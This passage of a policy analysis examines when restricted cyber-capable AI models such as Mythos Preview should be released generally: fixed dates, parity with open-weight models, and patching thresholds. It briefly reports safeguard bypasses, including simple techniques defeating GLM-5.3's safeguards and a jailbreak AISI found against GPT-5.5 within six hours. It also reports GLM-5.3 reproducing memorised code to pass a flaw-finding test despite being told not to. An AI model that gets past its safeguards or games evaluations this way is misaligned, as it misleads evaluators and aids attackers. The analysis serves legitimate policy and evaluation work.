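The best-known time limit in US policy applies to a stage before the defender-only period. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", models whose cyber capabilities pass a government-set threshold. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

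A defender-only period like Glasswing's begins when the trusted partners get the model, so the 30 days come before it. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer could give the model to the government for 30 days and then to selected companies for two years without exceeding any limit in the order. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a one-day review would comply.

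The government had considered a longer review. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft Trump walked away from in May gave it 90 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that the longer timeline would slow product releases. In 2025, researchers floated the same 90 days for giving defenders early access to cyber-capable models. Their proposal concerns a defender-only period rather than a government review, so the shortening of the review is no evidence against it.

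Even 30 days may be hard to use well. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. It says agencies should use the whole window both to test the model and to use it for defence. It also warns that the government hires and clears specialists slowly, so an agency that starts recruiting when the model arrives will have few in place a month later.

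Outsiders can verify very little of this. The threshold is classified, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* notes that the order did not make the framework itself classified. The White House finished the framework by the August deadline but showed it only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of covered models among the things the public did not know. Without knowing which models the framework covers, outsiders can't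 tell whether a developer skipped the review or the government took longer than allowed.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. According to a person familiar with the briefing, it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It apparently leaves out open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that come close to the American frontier. A Chinese laboratory could therefore publish a comparable model on day 10 of a 30-day review, and the framework has no provision for this. Open-source developers also complain that they were largely left out when the government previewed the framework, as *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent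 advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports.

More recent agreements have set deadlines for supervising models, not for releasing them. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On 3 December, the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on the first deadlines (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and complete control standards and board reviews in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). An auditor with access to a developer's records could still help with a fixed end date by confirming when each partner actually received the model.

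The release of GPT-5.6 shows how restricted access can end without a date set in advance. On 26 June OpenAI launched the model to about 20 partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*) with government approval. The company had planned to open it to everyone that day but limited access at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Twelve days is far shorter than the median best windows in the game, which ranged from 77 to 175 days, but partners could not have known on the first day whether they had two weeks or six months. The think tank argues that such approvals amount to licensing, even though the order says it authorises no mandatory licence. It points out that OpenAI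 agreed to the limit two weeks after the government used export controls against Anthropic. If a government can delay a release by asking, a developer's fixed date holds only as long as the government doesn't object.

### How a fixed date goes wrong

People can disagree about when the period starts. Counting from Glasswing's announcement on 7 April, an 84-day period would have ended on 30 June and a 168-day period on 22 September. But about 150 of the partners joined on 2 June, and 84 days from then runs to 25 August. A developer can count from the announcement if it wants to release its model sooner, or from the day the last partner logged in if it wants to keep the model restricted. A similar dispute could arise under the federal framework. The government reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so a company may have used a model internally for months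 before the official period starts, and somebody may already have stolen it.

Slow onboarding can use up the period even when everyone agrees on the start date. The partners who joined Glasswing on 2 June would have had 28 days left of an 84-day period that began in April. The game's defenders need an average of 71 days to ship one patch. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff during the GPT-5.6 preview that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". At that pace, many defenders would get their accounts shortly before everyone else. Rosen and O’Brien report that, besides access, a hospital with a small security team needs tools that fit its systems, and people to help install them.

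A developer can set the end date a fixed number of days after most of the priority defenders have working access. But the date then depends on how fast the developer approves people, so the developer could postpone release by leaving applications in a queue. A second date, counted from the announcement, limits this delay. For example, a developer could promise release 90 days after four fifths of the partners on a published list have access, or 150 days after the announcement, whichever comes first.

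Extensions are the simplest way to turn a fixed date into an indefinite one. If defenders have not finished by day 90, the argument for another 90 days looks as good as the argument for the first 90, and it will look just as good on day 180. The developer and its partners, who already have the model, are best placed to ask for more time. The disclosure norm addresses this by allowing only one 30-day extension. A developer could adopt the same limit and require anyone who requests an extension to state which patches they will install during it. Outsiders could then check whether the extension had been worthwhile.

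A fixed end date can fail without being extended if a new model replaces the old one before the date arrives. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected defenders 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a rollout that began 69 days after the GPT-5.6 preview. Both gaps are shorter than 84 days. If a developer promised general release after 84 days but replaced each model on day 63 and started a new 84-day clock for its successor, it could keep every model restricted without missing a date for any model it still offered.

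Attaching the date to a level of capability prevents this. The developer would promise that on day 84 the public will get a model at least as good as the first one on a named cyber test, whichever model that is. The successor could have its own period for any capabilities beyond that level. Outsiders would always be about twelve weeks behind the selected defenders, but they would keep getting more capable models. It is harder to decide how much better a successor must be to justify a new period, and a developer that wants to delay can easily call every improvement a new level.

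A fixed end date also tells attackers when they will get access. A criminal group that knows the model will be available on 1 March can prepare accounts, servers and a list of targets in February, then start using the model on the first day. Another group may already hold an exploit for a flaw that nobody else has found. Since the release will let many more defenders look for that flaw, the group has a reason to use its exploit before the date. *The Oracle's Gambit* finds that early access for defenders is still the better option in a game where the attacker knows the window. But that attacker can take only one step a week on one flaw, so the game can't include a first-day rush.

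Keeping the date secret would hinder such planning, but it would also stop administrators from scheduling their patching and outsiders from checking whether the developer kept its promise. A better option for a developer with a hosted model is to keep the date public and open access in batches over the following weeks, watching the first accounts for signs of an attack before admitting the next batch. The developer also has to publish the schedule for the batches, because without one the last batch may never be admitted.

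## Releasing when open-weight models catch up

A developer that sets a release date in advance has to guess when attackers will have a substitute for its model. Under a parity condition, the developer instead waits until an open-weight model matches its own, which is evidence that attackers have one. Keeping the restriction after that would mainly burden defenders outside the programme, many of whom can't run the open-weight model themselves and would still be waiting for the developer's hosted one.

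If the developer waits until attackers have an equivalent model, outside defenders get no head start. Attackers will probably have a working exploit before these defenders finish patching, because a patch takes more steps than an exploit. To give outside defenders a lead, the developer has to give them access before attackers catch up, which means acting on a forecast of when that will happen.

Supporters of restriction can also answer that setting up an open-weight model is harder than using a hosted one, which takes only an account and a typed request. An open-weight model needs either rented or purchased hardware or a company to host it, as well as software that lets it act on other machines. A general release that includes the cyber capability would therefore still equip some opportunistic attackers who would never have set up the open-weight model. The number of such attackers depends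 on which open-weight model has caught up, which tasks it has caught up on, and how much it costs a beginner to run.

### How far behind open-weight models were in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test to measure the lag, comparing two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners and eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads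 and writes) per attempt.

The second was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish by itself. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when it was new. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September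 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| What the money bought | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length run on the range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One full-length run on the range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
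| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The two kinds of test give different dates for parity. Suppose Anthropic had restricted Opus 4.6 in February and promised to release it when an open-weight model caught up. If parity were measured on the narrow tasks, Anthropic would have had to release it in June, when GLM-5.2 caught up. It would not have had to do so under the range test, because GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled.

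AISI considers its range results the weaker evidence, because it has only a few ranges and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The ranges also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in July, placing GLM-5.2's cyber capability near that of Opus 4.6.

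A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about 35 to 55 per cent as long as those the leading model can complete.

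### Whether open-weight models have matched Mythos Preview

In July nobody could tell from these results whether an open-weight model would soon repeat the jump Mythos Preview had made in April. The next candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together before its weights came out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it averaged 17 steps on the range, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and that it finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

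Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3, and on 29 September Anthropic announced that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

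GLM-5.3's scores are less uniform than that announcement suggests. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) compares the model directly with Mythos Preview at building exploits. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* makes two comparisons with Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, one of them on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities. On the range, the best open-weight result here is Kimi K3's, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports Mythos Preview's result.

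| Test | Open-weight model | Restricted model | Parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits, 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 successes | Mythos Preview: 56 | Yes |
| Finding vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3: 84.5 | Mythos 5: 83.8 | Yes |
| Exploiting browser flaws (ExploitBench) | GLM-5.3: 54.4 | Mythos 5: 78.0 | No |
| Attacking a whole network (The Last Ones) | Kimi K3: 17 steps, 1 full attack in 10 | Mythos Preview: about 22 steps, 3 in 10 | No |

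The gap in the first row is 1.5 percentage points, which chance could easily produce with 410 attempts. In the last row, the average number of steps is a better guide than the count of full attacks, because two models that each complete one run in five on average could easily complete one and three of ten runs.

An open-weight model has therefore matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but has not been shown to match it at carrying an intrusion through a whole network. On CyScenarioBench, a set of 13 multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind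 fits these mixed results. Counting back from August, that would put it level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview.

If Glasswing had begun with a parity condition based on building exploits, the condition would have been met about five months into the programme. With a condition based on The Last Ones, Anthropic could still have been waiting in the autumn.

### Forecasting parity

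A developer that wants to act before open-weight models catch up needs to know roughly when that will happen. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, so between December 2026 and June 2027. Z.ai published the weights of an equivalent model, GLM-5.3, about three months after that forecast. The forecast may still prove right, since it was about many companies and only a few had such models by the autumn, but attackers need only one such model. A developer that had scheduled general release for December 2026 would have opened its model about three months after GLM-5.3's weights were published.

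AISI's lag of four to seven months would have given a better answer. Counting from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April, it gives a range of 7 August to 7 November, and GLM-5.3's weights came out within that range. The older lag of six to ten months would have given a range of October to the following February. However, one correct prediction is little evidence that the method works, and AISI had cautioned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps.

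Outsiders would have struggled to predict GLM-5.3 by watching for a bigger model. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai also writes that the cyber capability developed faster than it had expected, so a rival forecasting from outside could hardly have been precise.

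Open-weight developers give a short warning before they release weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eleven days before the date it had set for releasing the weights. Two weeks is too short for most defenders to patch anything, but a developer with a defender-only model could use that time to admit applicants it had already vetted. It could also widen vetted access when it forecasts that open-weight models will soon catch up, and delay general release until they do. If the forecast were wrong, more defenders would get the model too early, but the developer could still close their accounts.

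OpenAI had to judge how likely others were to replicate its language model GPT-2 in 2019, when it restricted the model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model with 1.5 billion parameters in November. In May, OpenAI said the factors it had considered included the likelihood and timing of replication, evidence of misuse, and demand from researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes this staged release.

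In August, two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-size GPT-2, which had cost them about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released the original eleven weeks later. It explained that, although others had released larger models since August, it had kept to its original plan because it wanted to complete a test of staged release. Replication made the final release less risky but did not determine when it happened. GPT-2 is also a lower-stakes precedent, since a fake article does less damage than a working exploit.

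### Whether a closed rival counts

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. It succeeded on an average of 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, which is within the margin of error. On The Last Ones it also averaged about 22 steps and finished two runs in ten. Because GPT-5.5 was already public, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its restriction, or had really imposed it because it was short of computing power. If the release condition had been that any public model matched Mythos Preview, Glasswing would have ended within weeks, before its partners had patched much.

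GPT-5.5 is a hosted model with safeguards, though, so a member of the public gets the capability AISI measured only by defeating them. Within six hours, AISI's researchers found a technique that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final result because of a fault in the version OpenAI supplied. A skilled attacker therefore probably had a substitute in the spring, at least for a while, but someone without AISI's expertise may not have.

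The fairest way to decide whether a closed rival counts is to test the version that an unvetted customer can buy, with its safeguards on. GPT-5.5-Cyber would not count, because it is a more permissive version for approved defenders. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks in June. That result mattered mostly to defenders choosing a supplier.

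Counting rivals' scores with safeguards off would also let two companies use each other to justify release. The first could open its model because the second's scores had caught up, and the second could then drop its own restrictions because the first had opened. Both would have met their conditions, even though no attacker had the capability before the first release.

### What counts as usable

The weights are useless to someone who can't run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it uses only 104 billion of them at a time, which reduces the computation, but the machine still has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes 2,800 gigabytes, or 35 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus whatever memory the computation itself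 needs. A criminal group with money can rent these, but a water utility's security officer is unlikely to try.

GLM-5.3 is much smaller than Kimi K3. Published accounts of its size range from 320 billion to 700 billion parameters, and even 700 billion would fit on nine such accelerators. Its arrival therefore matters more than Kimi K3's would have at the same score. Licences also matter, but mainly to legitimate users, because criminals can ignore the terms. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under a licence that allows almost any use, whereas Kimi K3's puts commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to it, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports. Defenders who want to rent Kimi K3 may therefore find fewer legitimate suppliers.

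When other companies host an open-weight model, users need no hardware of their own. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro through providers other than their developers. At the prices in its study, a day's worth of attempts would cost a beginner less than a monthly phone bill. This weakens the argument that only a hosted release by the original developer would give unskilled people easy access. Some difference remains, because the beginner still has to connect the model to attack tools and judge whether it is making progress.

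Reliability also affects usability, and a parity condition can account for it with the average cost of a successful attack, which is the cost of one run divided by the share of runs that succeed. If a run costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, a successful attack costs $500. That is much less than 20 hours of an expert's time costs, so a model that fails nine times in ten may be good enough for attackers who don't care which network they break into. Failures are a bigger problem against a network with working alarms, because each one may alert the defenders.

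A developer could define parity as the point at which an outsider with no special access can complete a named task with an open-weight model for less than a stated sum. Anyone with that much money could test a claim of parity by attempting the task.

### How to game parity

A developer can game the condition most easily by choosing the test after seeing the results. When GLM-5.3 launched, it had caught up with Mythos 5 on CyberGym but was 24 points behind on ExploitBench, so a developer could have used a real score to argue either that open-weight models had caught up or that they hadn't. The developer therefore has to name the test when the period begins.

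A fixed test can still mislead once the best models score nearly 100 per cent on it, because a weaker model can then match their scores while remaining far behind on harder tasks. In AISI's narrow suite, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of the six.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer testing a rival's open-weight model has little reason to find the best instructions and tools for it, and may give it too few tokens. AISI checked the effect of the token limit on its narrow tasks by raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million and using its full suite of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed one. The token limit may matter more on long attacks, because AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from extra tokens. Tools can also make up for a weaker model. The security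 company Aisle said in June that its AI system already outperformed Mythos in several tests, and a comparison of models without such tools would miss systems like this. One remedy is to let anyone submit a set-up for the open-weight model and count the best result.

Training on the answers produces the opposite error, in which an open-weight model catches up on the test but not in practice. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this does not help it find flaws that were in the original. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even after Irregular told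 it not to. Cutting off its internet access would not have prevented this because the code was already in its weights.

Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation doesn't always favour open-weight models. But ExploitBench is public and uses known flaws, so any developer can train on material about them, deliberately or by accident. A better test would use flaws that nobody has described publicly. Glasswing's partners have thousands of these. An independent evaluator could test both models on a sample that the partners had just patched, before any details were published.

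A rival can also force a release by publishing weights. A company that trains its models on other models' answers would gain from the release, because it could then collect answers from a stronger model than its own. Unlike the other tricks, this one actually gives attackers the capability on the day the weights appear, whatever the rival's motive. The developer can protect itself by promising no more than a hosted release at parity, which it can reverse if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

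### How parity keeps receding

A parity condition may never be met if the developer compares open-weight models with its newest closed model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 came close to completing The Last Ones in AISI's July results. Kimi K3 was more than 11 steps behind those models, compared with about five behind Mythos Preview in the spring. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match any given closed model within a year of its release but will never match the latest one.

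Naming the reference model may not be enough, because developers update models without renaming them. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, twice as often as the version AISI tested first. It also completed a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. The developer should therefore record the reference model's scores on the day the period starts and keep them as the target.

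Open-weight developers can also stop trying to catch up. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training to avoid advancing the frontier of cyber capability with open weights (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The same month, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover published weights, Chinese companies may keep their strongest cyber models within China.

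Having fewer dangerous open-weight models would help defenders and justify a longer restriction, since the restriction would still keep out opportunists. But a Chinese state agency could then have a model as good as Mythos Preview, or better, while no open-weight model that outsiders can test ever meets the condition. Organisations outside the programme would still be waiting for release when their most dangerous adversary already had the capability. A parity condition therefore needs a deadline, after which the developer must either release the model or show that the restriction still protects someone.

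## Waiting until critical flaws are patched

A patching condition keeps the restriction in place until defenders have cleared the critical flaws that the model has exposed, because the restriction still protects people while defenders fix them. Defenders can bring this condition closer through their own work, whereas parity depends on what rival laboratories publish. But people mean different things by "cleared", and the number of known flaws keeps growing while defenders work.

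### What happens to one flaw

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Programs use the library to check a website's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. The model built an exploit that let an attacker forge certificates and run, for example, a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

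After a model finds a flaw like this, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces it, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. They then report it privately to the software's maintainers. The wolfSSL maintainers have published a patch, and the flaw is listed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue as CVE-2026-5194. But a company that builds wolfSSL into its routers still has to put the patched version into new firmware, and each router's owner has to install it.

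A developer could count a flaw as resolved when the maintainers receive the report, when they publish the patch, or when router owners install it. Installation is the step that protects people, and it can come years after the report. The word "disclosed" is also ambiguous. Coopersmith (2026) points out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic uses the word for flaws it has reported to maintainers, whether or not the public knows about them. A developer that promised release once it had "disclosed" every critical flaw could keep that promise before anyone had written a patch.

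### How many flaws defenders have fixed

The 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners had found by June were mostly in the partners' own software, and no public record shows how many they have fixed. There are better figures for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
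|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23 a week. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

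The actual situation may be better than that. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss patches. Many reports may also not describe real vulnerabilities, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first.

In November the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, received 45 such unchecked reports from OSS Scanner, a service that open-source projects can join to get Anthropic's findings without human review. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The maintainers therefore had 41 real problems to deal with, and eleven were outstanding two weeks later. A count of unfixed reports can thus overstate the danger to users while giving a fair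 idea of the maintainers' workload.

Many flaws have not yet been reported to the people who could patch them. By 2 November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by this route. That left up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws unreported, though some were duplicates or not ones maintainers would bother to fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the backlog to a shortage of people to validate findings. Some maintainers had also asked the company to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. A developer that promises release once flaws are patched therefore partly controls the date, because maintainers can't patch flaws they haven't been told about.

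Organisations that own their code can move much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of its browser, Firefox 150. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla can also send the new version directly to its users' machines, which the volunteers behind a library like wolfSSL can't do.

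Anthropic's business customers patched at a similar speed in the spring, using Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 700 a week. Anthropic explains that these companies were mostly fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A single patching condition that covers both kinds of software will therefore not be met until the volunteers finish their fixes.

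### Akrites and Gold Eagle

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a new body meant to speed up this work, on 25 June with backing from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Its shared response team handles flaws in critical open-source software, so that maintainers deal with one partner instead of receiving the same report from five companies. If a critical package has no active maintainer, the team will fix the latest version itself. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, reported in August that Akrites would begin accepting reports the following month. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in usage credits to organisations that help to secure open-source software.

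The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, on 14 July under Executive Order 14409. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are involved. Gold Eagle collects reports from across industry, decides which vulnerabilities are most urgent and tells defenders how to fix them. It also validates AI-generated reports and removes duplicates, according to CISA guidance quoted in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* by the law firm Wiley.

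Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). When the programme launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The announcement gave no count of flaws received or fixed, so nothing in it could be used in a release condition.

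### Why the list needs a date

Suppose defenders start with 10,000 open flaws, find 300 more each week and fix 400. The backlog shrinks by 100 a week, so they clear it in 100 weeks. If a better model then finds 600 flaws a week and defenders still fix 400, the backlog grows by 200 a week and never clears. A developer that waits for the backlog to clear therefore has to wait longer as AI improves, even though better AI also makes it more likely that attackers have a substitute for the withheld model.

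If the developer freezes the list on day one, the defenders can clear it in 25 weeks, however many new flaws the better model finds. They take longer if they also work on new flaws:

| Condition | Time to meet it | Unlisted flaws then open, at 300 new a week | At 600 new a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty queue | 100 weeks at 300 new a week, never at 600 | 0 | – |
| Frozen list, all fixes go to listed flaws | 25 weeks | 7,500 | 15,000 |
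| Frozen list, half the fixes go to listed flaws | 50 weeks | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The last two columns show the main objection to a frozen list. An attacker who gets the model in week 25 can use a flaw that defenders found in week two. The developer can reduce this problem by closing the list after the first thorough scan instead of on the first day, but some flaws will always be found after it closes. Anthropic's models had found 23,019 candidate flaws by 22 May, so a list that closed that day would have missed about 15,000 of those they had found by November.

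Urgent flaws found after the list is frozen can still be added if there is a limit on additions. At 400 fixes a week, a limit of 200 additions delays release by at most half a week. Without a limit, new additions could keep delaying release indefinitely.

Some people at Mozilla think the queue could eventually empty. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders could "finally find them all". Two weeks after announcing the 271 fixes, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Holley may be right about a browser with a large security team. But programmers keep adding new code with new flaws, and an empty queue shows only that defenders have fixed the flaws they found, not how many remain undiscovered.

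The developer also has to decide which flaws belong on the list, because a word like "critical" doesn't settle it. Mozilla reserves its critical rating for flaws that are already public or being used by attackers. None of the 271 flaws had that rating, so a promise to wait until Firefox's critical flaws were patched would not have covered any of them.

A short list of flaws to patch before release may be enough, since attackers use few of the flaws that defenders publish. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. One was in the publishing software Ghost and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number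 may also be low because few attackers had a model that could write the exploits, in which case it could rise after release. A list limited to flaws in widely used software that let outsiders attack over the internet would cover much of the risk with far fewer entries.

### Checking a list that outsiders can't read

Publishing the list would tell attackers where the unpatched flaws are, but if it stays secret, the public has to rely on the developer's reports. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of Glasswing's findings had been patched and that Anthropic was just telling people to "trust us" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). There are several ways to check patching progress without revealing the flaws.

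Anthropic already uses one of them, called a hash commitment. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, so a developer can publish the hash of a flaw's description immediately and publish the description itself after the flaw is patched. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the developer has not altered the description.

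Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 of these entries on 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. Outsiders see only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the project's maintainers, after which they also see its status and severity. The project's name appears when the disclosure window closes. Under Anthropic's policy, the window normally closes 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

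A matching hash proves only that the description is the one Anthropic committed to. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so a copy of the ledger that someone else saved is better evidence of the date. The ledger also doesn't show what Anthropic left out. Anthropic could fix both problems by publishing a single hash of the complete list, with the number of entries, on the day the list closes. An auditor could then tell if an entry had disappeared.

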